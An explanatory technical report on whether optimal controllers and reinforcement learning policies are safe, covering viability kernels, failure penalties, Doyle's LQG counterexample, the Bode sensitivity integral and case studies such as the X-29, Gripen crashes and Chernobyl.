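# Safety and Optimality in Control, and the Practice of Penalizing Failure in Reward Functions

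## Background: controllers, rewards and what counts as safe

A controller is a rule that determines, moment by moment, what a machine does next: how hard a car brakes, how much torque a robot's knee applies, how far a valve opens. Engineers usually want the machine to do its task well, which may mean quickly, cheaply or with little effort, and never to end up in certain conditions, such as a collision or a fall. In reinforcement learning, where a computer program finds the rule by trial and error, practitioners often combine these two demands in a single score by subtracting a fixed amount, the failure penalty, whenever the machine fails. Whether the rule with the best score is also safe is a mathematical question, and answering it requires exact definitions of "best" and "safe".

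### States, actions and policies

Suppose a car is driving straight at a stationary obstacle. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Here it is $x = (d, v)$, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $v$ is the car's speed. The *action* $u$ is whatever the controller can set, here the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The brakes can slow the car by at most $a = 8$ m/s², so each second of full braking removes 8 m/s of speed.

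The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same car as an example, with slightly stronger brakes and time steps of 0.1 s. In each step the distance shrinks by $0.1v$ and the speed changes by $0.1u$.

A *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action to every state, such as "brake fully when closer than 30 m, otherwise hold speed". Control engineers call this a "controller" or "feedback law". If the dynamics are deterministic, the starting state and the policy determine the system's whole future path, called its *trajectory*.

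### Rewards, returns and value functions

To say which policy is best, the designer chooses a *reward* $r(x, u)$, a number that the system receives at each step. Yang and colleagues use $-u^2$, which penalizes hard braking and gives the best possible score, zero, to a car that never brakes. In *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (2020), the aim is to avoid collisions and keep travel time short. One could express the second aim as a reward of $-1$ for every second on the road. Control engineers tend to minimize a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped.

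The *return* adds up the rewards along a trajectory:

$$G(x, \pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, u_t).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how late it comes. It keeps the infinite sum finite when the rewards are bounded, and it determines how far ahead rewards have much effect on the score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 s, a reward one second away has 90% of its full weight, one ten seconds away has 37%, and one a minute away has about 0.24%. A late reward can still dominate if it is big enough. In continuous time the weight is $e^{-t/\tau}$ instead of $\gamma^t$, and the constant $\tau$ (about ten seconds in this example) serves as the time horizon.

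The *value function* $V(x)$ is the best return that any policy can obtain from the state $x$. It satisfies

$$V(x) = \max_u \left[\, r(x, u) + \gamma V(f(x, u)) \,\right],$$

which is to say that the best return from here equals the reward for the best first action plus the discounted best return from wherever that action leads. The identity has a practical use. Anyone who knows $V$ and $f$ can act optimally without planning far ahead, by comparing the bracketed quantity across the available actions and taking the largest. All the long-run consequences are already inside $V$.

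Optimal control and reinforcement learning both look for a policy with the highest return. Optimal control traditionally starts from a model $f$, perhaps derived from the laws of mechanics, and calculates the policy from it. Reinforcement learning, whose standard textbook is by Sutton and Barto (2018), usually does without a given $f$. The program tries actions, at first more or less at random, records what happens and uses the record to improve its policy. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of both fields, that model-driven methods give guarantees for known operating conditions, while data-driven methods adapt to new conditions but sacrifice guarantees. Some reinforcement learning programs blur the distinction by learning an estimate of $f$ and then planning with it. The difference still matters a good deal for safety, because a program that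 learns only from experience has to brake late to learn what happens when it does.

### Why avoiding failure one step at a time is not enough

The *failure set* $\mathcal{X}_F$ contains the states that the system must never enter. Designers can usually write it down easily. For the car it is $d < 0$, so a car that stops just touching the obstacle counts as safe. A policy is safe from a given starting state if the trajectory it produces never enters the failure set. This report uses "safe" in this sense, following *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough analysis of the failure penalty.

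A controller can rule out, at every step, any action that leads directly into the failure set and still fail, because it can reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, if the car is 20 m from the obstacle and moving toward it at 20 m/s, no available action causes a crash in the next tenth of a second, but a crash is already unavoidable. Full braking takes $20/8 = 2.5$ s to stop the car, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 25 m and has only 20. With the brakes fully on, it reaches the obstacle after 1.38 s, still moving at about 9 m/s.

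The step-by-step rule does even worse than this suggests. In the dynamics of Yang and colleagues, braking changes the car's speed in one step and its position only in the step after, so the next position does not depend on the brake. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 m per step, so the rule permits every action until the obstacle is less than 2 m away and then forbids them all, with no stage in between at which it would have helped.

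Looking a few steps further ahead may not help either. Yang and colleagues controlled their car with a model predictive controller, which uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. It planned five steps (half a second) ahead, minimizing braking effort while keeping the planned positions clear of the obstacle. Hard braking wasn't needed within the half-second covered by the first plans, so the controller delayed it. By the fourth step the car was braking as hard as it could, but it could no longer avoid a collision. With a ten-step look-ahead, the controller stayed safe from nearly every state from which any controller could. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the general rule for cars that a planner never needs to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop. At 20 m/s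 with these brakes, that is 2.5 s, or 25 steps.

### The viability kernel

The useful dividing line, then, runs between states from which failure is still avoidable and states from which it is not. The *viability kernel* is the first group:

$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{\, x : \text{some policy keeps } x_t \notin \mathcal{X}_F \text{ for all } t \geq 0 \,\}.$$

All other states are *unviable*. They include the states in the failure set (if failure is final) and states like the car's at 20 m, which Thomas and colleagues call "irrecoverable".

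For the car the kernel has a simple formula. Braking at the full rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, and so covers $v^2/2a$. If $d \geq v^2/2a$, the policy "brake fully now" avoids the obstacle, which puts the state in the kernel. If $d$ is smaller, that policy hits the obstacle. Any other policy has covered at least as much ground by every moment, so it hits the obstacle too, and no later. Hence

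$$\mathcal{X}_V = \{\, (d, v) : d \geq v^2/2a \,\}.$$

With $a = 8$ m/s² the car needs 6.25 m to stop from 10 m/s, 25 m from 20 m/s and just over 56 m from 30 m/s. The constant braking rate is a simplification. The argument would still hold with a braking-distance function measured on real brakes, like the one *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* uses.

Being in the kernel only means that safety is still possible. At 40 m and 20 m/s, the car has 15 m to spare and can hold its speed for three quarters of a second. At 25 m, only full braking keeps it in the kernel, and any delay takes it out permanently. So a safe policy can take any action in the interior, but at the edge it must choose one that keeps the car in the kernel. This gives a definition of safety equivalent to the first, that a policy is safe if it never leaves the kernel when started anywhere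 inside it.

The concept comes from *viability theory*, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in 1976 and set out in a 1991 book of that name. The theory studies systems that must always stay within certain limits, and its basic problem is to find the kernel and then the actions that keep a system inside it. Aubin was originally inspired by the biologist Jacques Monod's *Chance and Necessity*, and he had living things and economies in mind as much as machines.

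Few systems have a kernel that fits on one line, so in practice one computes it. The standard algorithm starts with all states outside the failure set, removes those from which every action leads out of the current set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. For the car at 20 m/s, using steps of 0.1 s, the first pass removes distances under 2 m, the second those under 3.92 m, and the third those under 5.76 m. After 25 passes the boundary settles at 26 m. The extra metre comes from the time steps, since the discretized car covers each tenth of a second at the speed it had when the step began. For continuous states, nobody can carry out these operations exactly on arbitrary sets. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore uses a grid of finitely many states. The algorithm is certain to stop on this grid, and its result approaches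 the true kernel as the grid gets finer. However, the number of grid points multiplies with every quantity added to the state.

*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the space outside the failure set is unviable for one system, a simulated small racing car near an obstacle. They sampled 12,000 states and tried 22 emergency manoeuvres from each, combining braking and steering. Of the states clear of the obstacle, 2.60% led to a collision with all 22 manoeuvres. The share was 0.34% below 1 m/s and 4.37% above 4 m/s, and a rise with speed is expected from the $v^2$ in the braking formula. The overall figure depends on where they sampled, and it would be an overestimate only if a manoeuvre outside the 22 could avoid some of these collisions. With a single manoeuvre the share was 6.53%, and from eighteen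 onwards it hardly changed.

### Time to failure

Once the car is in an unviable state, the policy still affects when it crashes. The *time to failure* is the longest it can last. For the car, full braking gives the longest time,

$$T = \frac{v - \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}}{a},$$

which is 1.38 s at 20 m and 20 m/s, against 1 s with no braking at all. The worst case lies just outside the kernel, where the square root is close to zero and $T$ comes close to $v/a$. So if the car never exceeds 20 m/s, no unviable state lasts longer than 2.5 s. This is the same number as the 25 passes of the algorithm, and for the same reason: each pass finds the states from which the car cannot survive one step more.

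Massiani and colleagues assume that a single bound on the time to failure covers every unviable state. Thomas and colleagues likewise require that a violation follow within some fixed number of steps of entering an irrecoverable state. This is a substantive assumption, and it can fail in theory. A common model of walking treats the body as an upside-down pendulum, which takes longer to topple the closer it starts to its balance point. Massiani and colleagues point out that from some states in this model, a fall may be unavoidable and yet take infinitely many steps. They do not believe this happens with real legs. In numerical studies of this and similar models, a walker that can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps, and experience with robots is consistent with this. They consider the model good for designing controllers, which stay well away from the edge of the viability kernel,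 but poor at predicting how long a walker takes to fall once a fall is unavoidable.

### Stability, robustness and bounded risk

Engineers use several other words for good behaviour that are easy to confuse with safety in this sense.

*Stability* means that a system stays close to a desired operating point or returns to it after a disturbance. A cruise control that brings the car back to 20 m/s after every gust of wind is stable in speed, but it will still drive into the obstacle. A system can also be safe without being stable. In the pendulum model of walking, some states belong to the viability kernel because the walker can avoid falling forever from them, even though no policy can bring it to rest. However, Brunke and colleagues list stability among the possible safety requirements, so "safe" sometimes includes stability in the control literature.

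*Robustness* means that a good property survives disturbances or errors in the model. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) apply the term to safety, so a robust policy stays out of the failure set despite noise or an adversary. They warn that other authors use it to mean that the return stays high when conditions change. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes may deliver anything from 6 m/s² on a wet road to 8 m/s² on a dry one. To stop in every case, it needs $400/12$, or 33.3 m. On a dry road it could stop in 25 m, so a robust policy makes it brake more than 8 m earlier than necessary. The viability kernel also has a robust version, which contains the states from which some policy avoids failure whatever the disturbance does. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the kernel this way.

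*Bounded risk* means accepting a chance of failure up to some limit. Suppose the wet-road figure of 6 m/s² applies 2% of the time and the dry one otherwise. From 30 m the car then stops in time with probability 98%, which is acceptable to someone who tolerates a 5% risk but not to someone who tolerates none. The kernel can therefore be defined in more than one way when the dynamics involve chance. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it contains the states where the lowest achievable probability of a violation is zero. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) require only that some policy avoid failure with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over a limited number of steps.

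They can hardly avoid the limit, because they allow noise of any size. If every step carries a one in ten thousand chance of failure that no policy can remove, a system running ten steps a second has about a 3% chance of surviving an hour and zero probability of surviving for ever. The strict kernel is then empty, and no policy can meet the requirement never to fail.

### Three grades of safety

Brunke and colleagues write each safety requirement as a function $c(x, u)$ that must not exceed zero (for the car, $c = -d$). They sort the methods in their field into three levels by how strongly each guarantees safety.

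- Level III, constraint satisfaction guaranteed: $c(x_t, u_t) \leq 0$ at all times.
- Level II, satisfaction with a stated probability: $\Pr\left(c(x_t, u_t) \leq 0\right) \geq p_c$, for some $p_c$ below 1.
- Level I, satisfaction encouraged: the system may exceed the limit, and the method discourages this, either with a penalty in the objective or with a cap on the expected total of $c$ over a trajectory (the form used in constrained Markov decision processes).

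The Level II formula applies to each moment separately. If violations were independent from step to step, a 99% probability of satisfying the constraint at each of the 25 steps of an emergency stop would give a 78% probability of satisfying it at all of them. Eisele and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability that the constraint holds throughout the whole period.

Massiani and colleagues (2025) classify "never enter the failure set" as a Level III requirement. Penalizing failure is a Level I method in this scheme, whatever the size of the penalty.

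### The constrained problem and the penalized problem

To state the two problems, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ the set of safe ones, and let the system start at a state $x$ in the viability kernel.

$$\text{Constrained:}\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} G(x, \pi) \qquad\qquad \text{Penalized:}\quad \max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; G(x, \pi) - p\,\rho(x, \pi)$$

Here $p \geq 0$ is the failure penalty, a constant that the designer picks, and $\rho$ is what Massiani and colleagues in 2021 called the discounted risk. If the policy $\pi$ leads from $x$ to failure at step $T$, then $\rho = \gamma^T$; if it never fails, $\rho = 0$. The system receives the penalty once, discounted like any other reward, and the process then ends with no further reward. Papers differ on what happens after failure. Thomas and colleagues keep the system in the failed state and subtract $C$ at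 every step from then on, which is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that single penalty is a hundred times as large as $C$, so comparing penalties across papers requires checking how each paper applies them.

The car starts 45 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, with the reward $-u^2$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$. Braking at a constant 5 m/s² stops it within 41 m, for a return of about $-828$. Coasting into the obstacle requires no braking, so its return is 0. The constrained problem excludes coasting, but the penalized problem allows it with a score of about $-0.8p$, so its rank depends on $p$.

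The two problems also require different knowledge. To restrict the choice to $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$, one has to know which policies are safe. This requires knowing the viability kernel, or part of it, which in turn requires knowing the dynamics. The penalized problem requires only the ability to recognize a failure when it happens. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can work on it without modification, because only the reward has changed.

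## In what sense safety and optimality conflict

Engineers who say that safety and optimality conflict may mean any of three things. A safety requirement may lower the best achievable return. The best policy may operate at the edge of what is safe, so that a small error in the model is enough to cause a failure. Or a learning program may make its policy less safe while adjusting it for a higher return. People often conflate these claims, although fixing one problem may not fix the others.

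### What a constraint costs

The constrained problem offers fewer policies to choose from than the same problem without the constraint, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} G(x, \pi) \;\leq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} G(x, \pi).$$

A safety constraint can never raise the best achievable return. It leaves that return unchanged if at least one policy that is optimal without the constraint is safe, and lowers it otherwise. Even when a safe policy is optimal, unsafe policies may achieve the same return, so a designer who drops the constraint may get an unsafe one.

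The constraint greatly lowers the best possible score for the car 45 m from the obstacle, which loses score whenever it brakes. Coasting into the obstacle scores 0, while braking at about 4.55 m/s², which is enough to avoid the collision, scores $-738$. No safe policy can score 0, because the car must brake to stop.

Now suppose the car has to park in a bay 10 m short of the obstacle, and receives a reward of 1 when it stops there and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is discounted, the best policy is to park as quickly as possible. That policy never takes the car within 10 m of the obstacle, so the constraint does not reduce the return.

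A learning program that starts out braking much too early on the parking task will learn to brake later. If the brakes vary from one attempt to the next, each step toward later braking raises the chance of a collision, even though the best policy is safe. The gradients of two objectives can point in opposing directions at the current policy even if a single policy is best for both.

### Why the optimum sits at the edge

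The optimal plan, braking at 4.55 m/s², stops the car exactly at the obstacle, because any plan that stops short could score higher by braking more gently over a longer distance. A reward for speed has the same effect. If the car must stop at the obstacle as soon as possible without exceeding 20 m/s, the best policy is to hold its speed until 25 m remain and then brake fully, which takes 3.5 s in all. The car is on the boundary of the viability kernel from the moment it starts to brake.

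If the brakes are 10% weaker than modeled and slow the car at 7.2 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 27.8 m to stop. It has only 25 m, so it hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, almost a third of its original speed.

A larger failure penalty would not help here. The car never fails in the model, so the penalty never applies, and stopping 3 m short of the obstacle scores no better than stopping at it. When a constraint lowers the best achievable score, the best safe policy usually operates at the constraint's limit, because any further improvement would violate the constraint.

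### Doyle's counterexample

Control theorists found a similar tendency in problems with no safety constraint. Their standard optimal control problem is LQG, for linear, quadratic and Gaussian. The state responds linearly to the action, the cost is quadratic in both, and Gaussian noise disturbs the state and the measurements. The optimal controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from the noisy measurements and a set of fixed gains to turn that estimate into an action.

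The property in question is stability with some room for error. A *gain margin* is the range of factors by which an action's real effect can differ from its modelled effect without making the feedback loop unstable. For example, brakes at 90% of their modelled strength have a factor of 0.9. A *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle, where 360° is a full cycle of oscillation. An optimal controller that can measure the whole state exactly has generous margins, whatever the weights in the cost function. In continuous time, it stays stable for any factor above one half and has a phase margin of at least 60°.

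In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked whether any such guarantee survives once the controller has to rely on a Kalman filter. A system with two states was enough to show that none does:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + m u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Left alone, both states grow. The controller sees only $y$. The noise $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and the noise $v$ has intensity 1, and the cost adds up $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$ over time. The number $m$ is the true strength of the action, which the controller takes to be 1. The optimal control gains are proportional to $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$ and the filter gains to $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}$, and the loop can be stable only if

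$$1 - \frac{d + f - 4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

As $q$ and $\sigma$ grow, both limits approach 1, and an arbitrarily small error in $m$, in either direction, destabilizes the system. Even with the most favourable choice, $q$ and $\sigma$ close to zero, the system is stable only if $m$ lies between 0.875 and 1.0625.

The filter uses the model to predict the effect of each action. If the real effect is stronger, the filter treats the excess as a disturbance, and the controller responds to it. The error $m - 1$ therefore passes through both sets of gains and enters the stability conditions multiplied by $df$. A designer who worries about deviations from the target and penalizes them more heavily, by increasing $q$, moves this loop closer to instability.

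Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) treated Doyle's example as a learning problem in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and showed that the result carries over to reinforcement learning. They set $q$ and $\sigma$ to 1,000 and used time steps of 0.1 s. The optimal controller then tolerates factors from 0.9802 to 1.0007, so an actuator 0.1% stronger than expected makes it unstable. They searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. They did not build the model into the form of the policy, though they used it to compute exact rewards and gradients to save simulation time. The best policy had a cost function value 8.3% above the optimum and tolerated factors from 0.9633 to 1.0109. This range is wider but still useless on real hardware, where a policy learned in simulation could easily meet a larger discrepancy.

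Doyle's result rules out a margin that holds for every LQG controller, but any particular controller has some margin. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) gives a bound on how much model error a given LQG design can tolerate, and the bound depends on the system and its gains. Doyle's counterexample is also somewhat special, because the same noise enters both states at once. If the noise enters only alongside the action, a large $\sigma$ instead restores nearly all of the margin that the controller would have with exact measurements. So the optimum may or may not be fragile, and the designer has to check because the score does not show which.

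### The Bode sensitivity integral

An older result limits every controller, optimal or not. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published it in 1945 in work on feedback amplifiers.

Feedback affects slow disturbances differently from fast ones. Let $L(j\omega)$ be the response of the whole loop, controller and machine together, to an oscillation of frequency $\omega$. The *sensitivity* at that frequency is

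$$S(j\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + L(j\omega)}.$$

Where $|S|$ is 0.1, feedback reduces the effect of a disturbance to a tenth. Where it is 2, feedback doubles it. Provided that the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, every controller that stabilizes the machine satisfies

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(j\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_k \operatorname{Re}(p_k).$$

The $p_k$ are the loop's *unstable poles*, the rates at which deviations grow when nothing corrects them. A pole of $p$ means growth like $e^{pt}$. If the loop has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero. The integral is negative over frequencies where feedback helps, so it must be positive by an equal amount over frequencies where feedback makes matters worse. For an unstable machine the total is positive, so the positive part is larger than the negative part.

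The peak of $|S|$, written $M_s$, also measures how close a stable loop is to instability. The loop reaches the verge of instability when $L$ passes through $-1$, and $1/M_s$ is the smallest distance between $L$ and that point. The phase margin is therefore at least $2\arcsin(1/(2M_s))$.

Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy's *What's New is What's Old* uses the integral to retune NASA satellites. One example compares controllers for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by changing its own speed. The controllers had between 50% and 150% of the original bandwidth, which is roughly the range of frequencies a controller responds to. The one with the highest bandwidth was best at suppressing slow disturbances, but its peak sensitivity was 3.29, compared with 1.34 for the one with the lowest, and its phase margin was 26°, compared with 61°.

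### Stein's lecture and the X-29

Gunter Stein, who worked at Honeywell and taught at MIT, based a warning on the integral in *Respect the Unstable* (1989), the first Bode Prize lecture of the control engineers' society. He called the integrated log sensitivity "dirt" and compared a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of any.

Although the integral runs over infinitely many frequencies, a designer can't spread the dirt so thinly that no frequency suffers much. In the printed version of the lecture, Stein (2003) explains that this would require the loop to behave exactly as designed up to very high frequencies. No hardware does, because structures bend, actuators lag, and computers sample at a finite rate. All the dirt has to fit below what Stein called the *available bandwidth*, $\Omega_a$, the frequency up to which the real loop stays close to the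 design.

This turns the integral into a rough design formula. Suppose that the sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to $\Omega_1$, the limit of good performance, then stays level at $M_s$ until $\Omega_a$, and equals 1 beyond. The level stretch keeps the peak as low as possible. With one unstable pole $p$, the integral becomes

$$\Omega_1 (\ln M_s - 1) + (\Omega_a - \Omega_1) \ln M_s = \pi p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_s = \exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

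The peak grows exponentially with the ratio of the unstable pole to the available bandwidth. Stein used the same reasoning to explain why a long broomstick is easy to balance on one's hand and a very short one is impossible. The short one falls faster, but the person reacts no faster.

Stein's main case was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable for efficiency, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downward, which works against the lift and adds weight. They wanted mild instability at supersonic speed, but the point where lift acts moves forward as an aircraft slows down, which made the instability severe below the speed of sound. The unstable pole reached 6 rad/s, at which a deviation doubles in 0.12 s, too fast for any pilot to control unaided for long.

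Stein put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and wanted good performance up to 3 rad/s. The formula gives a peak sensitivity of 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of about 34°. A realizable loop that Stein built to this shape had 35°, but the military specification required 45°. By the same formula, guaranteeing 45° would have required an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, roughly twice what the aircraft had. Giving up performance entirely ($\Omega_1 = 0$) would have raised the guaranteed margin only to 36°.

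The design teams did not make this calculation at the start. Their optimization software produced controllers without showing the limit, and they argued about why none met the specification. The aircraft eventually flew because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It completed 374 test flights without an accident, so the missing 10° did not make it unsafe in practice. But the margin was a reserve against whatever the engineers had failed to model, and they had less of it than they thought they needed. Stein's rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, and for the X-29 it was less than seven times.

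### Limited controls: Gripen and Chernobyl

Stein also stressed that a controller can stabilize an unstable machine only within a limited region, because its actuators have limits. The simplest case is $\dot x = px + u$ with $|u| \leq U$. Once $|x|$ exceeds $U/p$, even the strongest possible action can't stop the deviation from growing. The viability kernel is therefore the interval from $-U/p$ to $U/p$, and it shrinks as the instability gets worse. Limits on how fast an actuator can move have a similar effect. In simulations of the X-29 with such a limit, a command only slightly larger than one the aircraft could follow sent it out of control.

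On 2 February 1989, a prototype of the Swedish fighter JAS 39 Gripen crashed on landing in one of its first test flights. The cause was an unstable oscillation in which the control surfaces could not move as fast as the controller commanded. The Gripen was also unstable by design, about half as severely as the X-29. Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen (1997) explain in *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* that the control system of an unstable aircraft typically provides a 45° phase margin, but a command that hits a rate limit takes effect late, and this lag drastically reduces the margin. An aircraft can therefore meet the specification for small movements and still lose most of its margin in large ones.

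Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in August 1993 during a display over Stockholm. The pilot, who had also flown the first, ejected unhurt. The Swedish accident board found that deficiencies in the control system had caused both crashes (SHK, *Rapport ML 1993:3*, 1993). Stein attributes the second crash to "similar causes", but the two crashes were not identical. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) treats the second as a non-oscillatory mismatch between pilot and aircraft.

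Stein's most dramatic example was the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded on 26 April 1986. At low power, more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the chain reaction, which produced more steam. At full power, other effects outweighed this one and kept the reactor stable. On the night of the accident, it was running at about 200 MW of heat instead of the normal 3,200, with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. During a turbine test, the steam content rose, and the rods went in at full speed but could not stop the rise in power. Stein estimated the unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 rad/s, much milder than the X-29's, but the reactor lacked control authority because its rods were too slow and started too far out. In Stein's reading, the control system, which included the operators and their rules, had driven the plant into a condition with no safe way back. The reactor was therefore in an unviable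 state before anything had broken.

Stein relied on early accounts that put much of the blame on the operators. These accounts claimed that the operators had broken a rule against running below 700 MW and switched off automatic shutdowns that would have saved the plant. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their own earlier findings, corrects both points. No such rule existed, and the turbine-linked shutdown that the operators blocked would probably not have saved the reactor. The emergency shutdown itself may have been the decisive factor. The emergency rods took 18 s to insert fully and had graphite sections at their lower ends. A rod that started fully withdrawn first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which strengthened the reaction there.

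The revision weakens Stein's case against the operators and strengthens the diagnosis of a control failure, because the action meant to return the reactor to safety initially made it more dangerous. The reactor's first fuel load came with fixed absorbers that kept the steam effect small. The designers later allowed the plants to remove them and keep the fuel in use for longer, which made the reactor less stable. In both this reactor and the X-29, the pursuit of efficiency reduced stability. Chernobyl and the Gripen crashes show how little room for error there is near the limit of stability, whatever brought the system there, but they do not show that an optimal controller is dangerous.

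### The same calculation for the X-59

NASA engineers still use Stein's method. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* applies it to the X-59, a supersonic research aircraft with a quiet sonic boom. Like the X-29, the X-59 had difficulty meeting the standard military margins in parts of its flight envelope, and its engineers worked out lower requirements suited to its mission. Its worst unstable pole, about 3.1 rad/s, is half that of the X-29, but its structure also starts to vibrate at half the frequency, about 33 rad/s. The controller therefore has a narrower range of frequencies to work in, and the problem is hardly easier.

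Grauer first rechecked the X-29 using detailed models of the aircraft. Grauer computed the integral for three versions of one control loop, with and without certain filters, and got 9.587 each time, even though the peak sensitivities differed. That value is $\pi$ times the unstable pole of 3.05 rad/s in the flight condition studied. Stein's figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth was also about right, but Stein had attributed the limit to the airframe's vibrations and the computer's sampling rate. According to Grauer, the vibrations started only at about 70 rad/s, and the limit came from the actuators in combination with the control law. One filter in the controller raised the available bandwidth from about 16 to 40 rad/s.

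Stein had presented the available bandwidth as a property of the hardware that no control design could change. If the controller can more than double that bandwidth, the formula gives a much less definite limit, although the integral itself is unaffected.

For the X-59, estimating bandwidth from the hardware alone overstated the aircraft's robustness relative to the detailed models. The peak sensitivities in those models suggested poor margins, but peak sensitivity determines only the guaranteed minimum margins. Grauer computed the actual margins directly and found them acceptable. The same caution applies to the 35° "ceiling" for the X-29, although that estimate was close to the phase margins of two models at Mach 0.9, which were 35.0° and 35.4°. Grauer concludes that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to design with.

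### How much of the conflict comes from the objective

In many tasks, success already requires avoiding failure. An aircraft that crashes does not arrive, and a walking robot that falls covers no more ground. A reward that reflects this may need almost no penalty for failure, and when a conflict does appear, the way the designer wrote the reward can be the cause. For example, suppose the car in the parking task receives $-1$ for every second until it has parked, instead of a reward of 1 for parking, and a collision ends the process. With a speed limit of 20 m/s, the car needs 3 s to park from 45 m away but only 2.25 s to hit the obstacle, so crashing now scores higher, even though both rewards seem to encourage fast parking.

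An incomplete measure of performance can have the same effect. Ruth and colleagues found that a satellite can point most accurately at a clearly lower bandwidth than that of the fastest controller with acceptable margins, because the fast controller amplifies disturbances such as noise from the star sensors. When the measure includes all the disturbances, the optimum moves away from the limit of acceptable margins, and lowering the bandwidth from that limit improves both accuracy and stability.

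Doyle's counterexample is open to a similar reply. The LQG cost is calculated as if the model were exact, so tolerating model errors does not improve a controller's score. Methods of *robust control*, which engineers developed partly in response to such examples, include the errors in the design problem, for instance by optimizing for the worst case within a stated range. Venkataraman and Seiler used a simpler method for reinforcement learning, multiplying each action during training by a random factor at most 40% above or below 1. Larger variation produced policies with larger margins but a higher cost under the original model. Adding more noise to the state during training would have been a mistake, since in Doyle's example a larger $\sigma$ makes the margins smaller.

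If the car plans for brakes of 7.2 m/s² instead of 8, it must start braking 27.8 m before the obstacle instead of 25 m. Stopping at the obstacle then takes 3.64 s instead of 3.5 s, so protecting against a 10% error in the brakes takes 4% longer. That is a real loss if the brakes turn out to be as good as the original model assumed. If they may not be, the faster plan was not the best one, and the apparent conflict between safety and optimality came from a mistaken assumption about the brakes.

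Rewriting the objective has limits, though. The Bode integral holds for every stabilizing controller, so no choice of objective would have given the X-29 low sensitivity at all frequencies. An optimizer given a range of possible errors will also leave no margin for errors outside that range. The car that plans for brakes 10% weaker than modeled is on the boundary of a smaller set of safe states, so if the brakes are 15% weaker, it hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s.

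## Keeping safety and performance separate: constraints and safety filters

Many control engineers avoid weighing safety against performance. They first determine which actions keep the system in a safe set, then optimize only over those actions. The main designs differ in how they find the safe set and when they override the controller that performs the task.

### Model predictive control and the terminal set

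Model predictive control, the method that drove Yang and colleagues' car into its obstacle, solves an optimization problem at every step. Starting from the current state $x_0$, it chooses $N$ actions, of which it carries out only the first:

$$\max_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r(x_i, u_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),\quad x_i \notin \mathcal{X}_F,\quad x_N \in \mathcal{X}_T.$$

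The last condition requires the plan to end in a *terminal set* $\mathcal{X}_T$. Without it, a plan can satisfy every other constraint and still end in an unviable state, as the car's five-step plans did.

The terminal set has to be *control-invariant*, meaning that from each of its states some action keeps the system inside it. For the car, the states where it is stopped short of the obstacle form such a set. If the controller has found a plan that ends in $\mathcal{X}_T$, then one step later the remaining $N-1$ actions are still valid, and adding one that keeps the car in $\mathcal{X}_T$ gives a new full plan. By the same reasoning, a valid plan exists at every later step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls this property recursive feasibility. The property holds only if the model is exact or the constraints leave a margin for its errors.

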